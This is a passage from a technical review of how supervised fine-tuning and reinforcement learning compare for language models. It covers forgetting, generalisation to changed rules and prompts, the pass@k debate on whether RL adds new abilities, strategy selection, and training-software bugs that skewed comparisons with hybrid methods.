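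Nie also found that the harsh SFT model and its student had moved almost equally far from the base model, although the SFT model forgot four times as much. Nie measured this distance by comparing the words in sampled responses, not by KL divergence, so the result casts more doubt on crude measures of drift than on *RL's Razor*.

The test also does not match the definition cleanly, because in the runs in the table the student trained on the teacher's words. The teacher continued the student's text for a short stretch, and the student imitated the continuation. When the teacher supplied only a next-token distribution, the student collapsed to 4 per cent on GSM8K. Better evidence for separating the effects of source and signal is that imitating a model's own fresh, correct responses preserved nearly as much as RL did, with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and no penalty for wrong answers.

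## Whether RL generalises better and adds new abilities

A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to apply a new one outside its training conditions. One influential 2025 paper claimed that RL teaches rules that carry over to unfamiliar versions of a task, while SFT teaches a model to repeat its training examples. Another claimed that RL gives a model no reasoning ability it lacked before. Later experiments have narrowed both claims.

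### The card game and the navigation task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks whose rules can be changed. In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training prompts and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" as its actions in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

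Both tasks have a text version and an image version. The image version allowed a different kind of test, in which the rules stayed the same but the pictures changed, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint. One copy of the model continued with SFT and the other with PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The results under changed conditions, in per cent, were:

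| Change between training and test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black suits to red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The figures for direction words give the accuracy of single moves. SFT lowered every score and RL raised every one, but RL's gains varied widely. With new card values, the RL model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands. Part of the gain also came from feedback by a verifier, which commented on each answer so that the model could revise it. When Chu and colleagues allowed one verification step, RL raised the score under the new card values by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten steps and the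 same amount of computation.

The two objectives alone do not explain the difference. Every training prompt stated the same card values, so a model that reads the rule and one that assumes those values can have the same SFT loss and earn the same reward. RL may have preserved the model's tendency to read the rule because it changed the model less, which would fit the experiments on forgetting.

RL also depended on the preceding SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, it wrote long, unstructured responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer, and no run improved. After far too much SFT, the model applied the training rule even when the prompt stated a different one, and RL did not restore its performance under the new rule. This is unsurprising, because RL still rewarded play under the old rule.

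### Varying the prompts

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse under SFT and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

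A model could fail this test because it had lost the skill or because it ignored the new names. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built an inconsistent version, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the puzzles in the consistent test and 93 per cent in the inconsistent one, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern in both games, but in the card game Qwen solved only 1 per cent of the inconsistent version.

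Their remedy was to replace the names of the moves with random words in each training example, so that the model could predict the demonstrated move only by reading the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, in per cent, were:

| Training | Original names | Numbers as names | Larger grid and two boxes | Inconsistent scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
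| SFT on moves alone | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the names in the prompts let the model handle new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, for which it needed demonstrations of reasoning. Lin and colleagues also tried a KL penalty that kept the SFT model close to the original. It helped with new instructions, though less than varying the prompts did.

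The comparison with RL is less reliable. Llama reached only 43 per cent on the original puzzles after RL, so it had not learned the task it was supposed to generalise. The Sokoban reward counted a move as correct only if it matched the recorded solution, although another move might have been just as good. The main comparison includes no RL run with varied names, and Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. RL still did better in one case, when Llama had to combine five cards instead of four (37 per cent against 23).

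The demonstrations with reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on the same game, so SFT was copying behaviour that RL had helped to produce. The demonstrations of moves alone came from a search program. The results from training on those show that SFT can generalise to new instructions without RL, provided that the instructions vary during training.

### Matching the amount of data

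RL usually trains on many more responses than SFT does, even when both use the same prompts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains its advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve tests of general reasoning outside mathematics. GRPO, with eight responses per prompt, raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on four kinds of dataset:

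| SFT data | Number of responses | General reasoning compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| One correct response per prompt | About 15,000 | Lower |
| As many correct responses as RL had found | About 39,000 | Slightly lower |
| As many responses as RL had sampled, right or wrong | About 138,000 | Similar |
| The same number, 90 per cent from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Higher |

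A model trained on a smaller set of about 10,000 responses, which left out the prompts that RL had never solved, did better on general reasoning than one trained on the set of 15,000. Hou and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers to prompts that are too hard for it harms its generalisation.

In the largest datasets, about 98,000 of the 138,000 responses (71 per cent) end in a wrong answer. SFT raises the probability of these responses as it does for correct ones, while GRPO lowers it. Adding them nevertheless improved general reasoning, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

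Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each response and found 138. They counted a method as covered once it appeared 100 times, but more methods will reach that count in a larger dataset even if their proportions stay the same. Their better evidence is that models trained on the larger datasets used the rare methods more often on new tasks and answered more questions correctly with them.

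RL still contributed to this result, because the RL-trained model wrote 90 per cent of the best mixture. The result shows that SFT can pass on what RL has produced, but not that SFT can do as well without RL. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture barely beat RL, by 42.6 to 42.5. SFT on responses from Qwen3-14B alone reached 39.7, even though Qwen3-14B is the larger model.

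The ten-point gain from RL may overstate how much reasoning improved, because some of it may come from stating answers more consistently. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing should score about 10 per cent, the base model scored 9.2 and the RL model 45.7. One of the SFT models scored only 1.1, so far below chance that it suggests the scoring software often failed to find an answer in the form it expected. If the average gives all twelve tests equal weight, MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about eight of the ten points. The base model scored only 10.9 on one of the other two.

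RL does not always transfer well either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on some tests of knowledge and planning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT did better than those trained with RL.

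Cheng and colleagues think the demonstrations, which came from Qwen3-32B, suited the Qwen model better than Gemma. Their SFT runs also used 50 times the learning rate of the RL runs, so the objective may not be the only reason SFT did more damage.

### The pass@k test

Better scores after RL could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems or that it solves familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by comparing models on pass@k, with k large enough to give them many attempts. For a single problem, a higher pass rate always means a higher pass@k. The order can reverse when we average over several problems, as in this invented example with two:

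| | Pass rate, problem A | Pass rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RL on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. The RL models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than the RL model when each had 128 attempts. Two other RL models started almost 30 per cent ahead of their base models on a hard competition test but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

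They concluded from this, and from the high probability that base models gave to the RL models' responses, that current RL draws on reasoning the base model already has. But they found that distillation from a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model solves.

The argument assumes that k, the number of attempts, is realistic, because with enough attempts any model would solve every problem by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. However, whether a model "already has the ability" then depends on how many attempts are allowed. A model with a pass rate of one in 100,000 on some problem would succeed within 1,024 attempts only about 1 per cent of the time. If RL raised its pass rate to 1 per cent, a user would reasonably say that the model had learned something.

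The argument also assumes that correct answers come from correct reasoning. When an answer can only be 1 or −1, as in the parity task, ten random guesses will include the correct one 99.9 per cent of the time, so pass@k would not measure reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, those with a pass rate below 5 per cent. The base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model on 23 of its 25.

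On the hardest problems of AIME, a competition for school students, the base model's reasoning was valid in five of the six successes that could be judged. The sample is small, but programming tests also suggest that the successes were not lucky guesses, because guessing is almost certain to fail a full set of unit tests.

A drop in pass@k after RL is good evidence that the model lost some solutions, but weaker evidence that it gained none, because the average can fall even if the model solves a few new problems. The training problems may also have been too easy to require new solutions. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model already scored 88.6 per cent on GSM8K. On such problems, RL can bring reward close to its maximum by making existing solutions more reliable, and the policy gradient reinforces the common ones fastest.

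### Longer training and harder tasks

Hou and colleagues summarise several replies to this argument. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that prolonged RL uncovers reasoning strategies that the base model could not reach. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that RL extended the base model's abilities on that measure. Their result is in tension with the hand-checked examples, in which the base model's reasoning was nearly always valid. Yiyou Sun and colleagues found that RL models could recombine skills they had learned but remained weak at tasks the researchers called transformative.

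Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes within one set of experiments. Usually, and especially in mathematics, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. The exception was BoxNet, a task on which the Qwen base model rarely succeeded:

| BoxNet, Qwen3-14B | Base model | After RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Pass@1024 | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The base model failed to solve two thirds of the BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, so its pass rate on most of these was probably below about one in a thousand. If its pass rate had been 3.8 per cent on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them. RL enabled the model to solve a further 17 per cent of the problems, even though it had trained only on mathematics. For Gemma, RL raised pass@1024 on BoxNet but lowered pass@1.

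The training data also mattered. On a set of programming problems, RL on mathematics alone and RL on a mixture of mathematics and code changed the Qwen model's pass@1024 in opposite directions. The base model therefore does not always outperform the RL-trained model when both get enough attempts. Like *ProRL*, Cheng and colleagues find that large gains in coverage generally appear where the base model's coverage was low.

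### Selecting among strategies

A gain in pass@1024 could still come from RL making a very rare method more common. To look for new methods, Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before RL and another 16 after, then used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the RL model's responses used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL responses used binary search, which is usually much faster.

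Sixteen samples are too few to establish that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, it has a 44 per cent chance of never using it in 16 attempts. Binary search is also standard in programming, so the pre-training data must have included it. RL probably changed the situations in which the model uses it.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of this change in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that, with a very small KL penalty, a model trained with RL uses only the strategies that training supported most when it meets a new problem, and picks among them in the same relative proportions as the base model. Suppose the base model uses algebra on a new problem 50 per cent of the time, exhaustive search 30 per cent and trial and error 20 per cent. If training supported algebra and search equally, and trial and error less,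 the trained model will use algebra 62.5 per cent of the time and search 37.5 per cent.

The chance of picking the right strategy rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent if the new problem requires search, but falls from 20 per cent to zero if it requires trial and error. In the same theory, SFT keeps only the strategies that the demonstrations support most, so a model whose demonstrator always used algebra would fail on both problems. The theory would explain why RL transfers well to some tasks and badly to others, and why SFT depends so much on who wrote the demonstrations. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that training problems share no features.

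In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before RL. They invented an arithmetic of 11 relabelled numbers, so that the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic, and set two types of problem. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it gets the result and has to find the starting number. Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion.

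They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with problems of two to five steps, demonstrating forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two. All three models reached about 80 per cent. The forward and backward models were nearly perfect on one type of problem and poor on the other, while the mixed model often picked the wrong strategy. RL on problems of six to nine steps then produced very different results:

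| Strategies in the SFT data | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after RL, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | About 80% | At least 95% |

Most of the mixed model's gain came from learning which strategy to use for which type of problem. The SFT demonstrations had not taught this, because they used the two strategies equally often for both types of problem. The model also got better at carrying out a strategy it had chosen correctly, but only when the RL problems were harder than those in the SFT data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce a strategy that was missing from the demonstrations.

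They also changed the proportions of the RL problems. When 90 per cent were evaluation problems, forward reasoning rose to about 90 per cent of responses. The model was matching strategies to problems, but the responses alone could give the impression that RL generally favours forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the increase in backtracking seen in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 may have a similar cause.

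The experiment used a small model, at most 1,000 training steps and a KL penalty that discouraged large changes to the model. There were also only two obvious strategies for the model to find. The results show that RL can have a large effect by combining existing strategies, but they do not rule out that longer training on other tasks would produce new ones.

### What prediction alone learns slowly

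The parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues show how much RL can add even when the method is already in the training data. The pre-trained models were always right in long responses and guessed in short ones. Suppose that a share q of a model's responses are long, and that training keeps only the correct responses. All the long ones survive but only half the short ones do, so the share of long responses becomes

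q / [q + (1 − q) / 2]

The odds of a long response, q / (1 − q), therefore double with every round of RL. If 1 per cent of responses are long at the start, six rounds raise the share to 39 per cent, above the one-third threshold at which greedy decoding starts to produce them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − q) / q, where q is the starting value. The rising share of long responses also explains why responses get longer during RL without any reward for length.

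Next-token prediction leaves the share of long solutions at its level in the data. To answer correctly under greedy decoding, the model must then learn to compute the parity in a single step, which is extremely hard for a neural network. On 50-bit inputs, with long solutions in a quarter of the data, models still performed at chance after about ten million training sequences. RL raised their accuracy to 100 per cent within a few updates. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction alone eventually succeeded, so the obstacle was the number of examples required, not the size of the network.

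RL also worked only after enough pre-training. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to it too early, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming correct, because the model had not yet learned the long method. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, RL added no ability here, since the base model already wrote correct solutions a quarter of the time. But in practice RL took the model from useless to perfect under greedy decoding, which more training on next-token prediction could not have done with reasonable resources. The experiment assumes that the pre-training data contain some complete solutions, even if rare, so it does not test whether RL can find a method that nobody has written down.

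### Combining SFT and RL

If SFT supplies methods and RL selects among them, developers might do better to combine the two than to run them in sequence. Many recent training techniques try to combine them, mainly because a model learns nothing through RL from prompts it never solves. Yu and colleagues describe some that add the two losses with changing weights, and others that use demonstrations for prompts the model fails and RL for those it can solve. Jiang and colleagues describe another design, in which the model receives the beginning of a correct solution and continues it. The SFT loss applies to the given part and the RL loss to the continuation.

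Several of these hybrid methods appeared to beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that the comparisons had used faulty SFT, because of two bugs in widely used training software:

- To save memory, software often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. In DeepSpeed, a training library, a setting that moves the optimiser to the computer's main memory caused it to use only the gradient of the first piece.
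- OpenRLHF, a program built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. Tokens in pieces with fewer response tokens therefore counted for more than they should have.

Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests, with most of the gain coming from the DeepSpeed fix. The hybrid methods used other software without the DeepSpeed bug, so it had lowered only the SFT results they were compared with. The SFT baseline for one hybrid method, SRFT, was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower.

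Limozin and colleagues then compared correct SFT, followed by 500 steps of GRPO, with the published scores of the hybrid methods:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, six tests | Science and general knowledge, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT (both losses in every batch) | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT (SFT or RL, depending on pass rate) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
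| Prefix-RFT (continues partial demonstrations) | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY (adds demonstrations to the GRPO groups) | 50.1 | 57.8 |

SFT followed by RL did best in mathematics, even in a version that had only 50 steps of RL and used less computation than the hybrids. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on the tests outside mathematics.

The gap was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen less mathematics in pre-training. SFT followed by RL scored 43.7, SFT alone 33.9 and the best hybrid 21.5. After SFT, the Llama model started RL earning about 60 per cent of the possible reward, so most groups of responses would have included at least one successful response. The hybrid runs began with almost no reward and improved slowly.

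Most of the hybrid scores come from the original papers. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and LUFFY scored 46.3 in mathematics instead of the published 50.1. This suggests that differences in set-up can change scores by as much as some of the gaps between methods. All the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model than the models being trained. A full stage of SFT might help less with weaker demonstrations.

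The bugs may have affected other comparisons of SFT and RL. Limozin and colleagues list LlamaFactory among the programs with the averaging bug, and it also has the DeepSpeed bug when developers use the memory-saving setting. Hou and colleagues used LlamaFactory for SFT, so their results may understate what SFT can do.

A higher score after SFT does not guarantee a better result after RL. Hou and colleagues cite research in which SFT scores predicted the final outcome poorly, and the over-trained model in the card game is an extreme case. Developers who plan to use RL therefore have to judge an SFT checkpoint by running at least some RL from it and seeing how well it learns.
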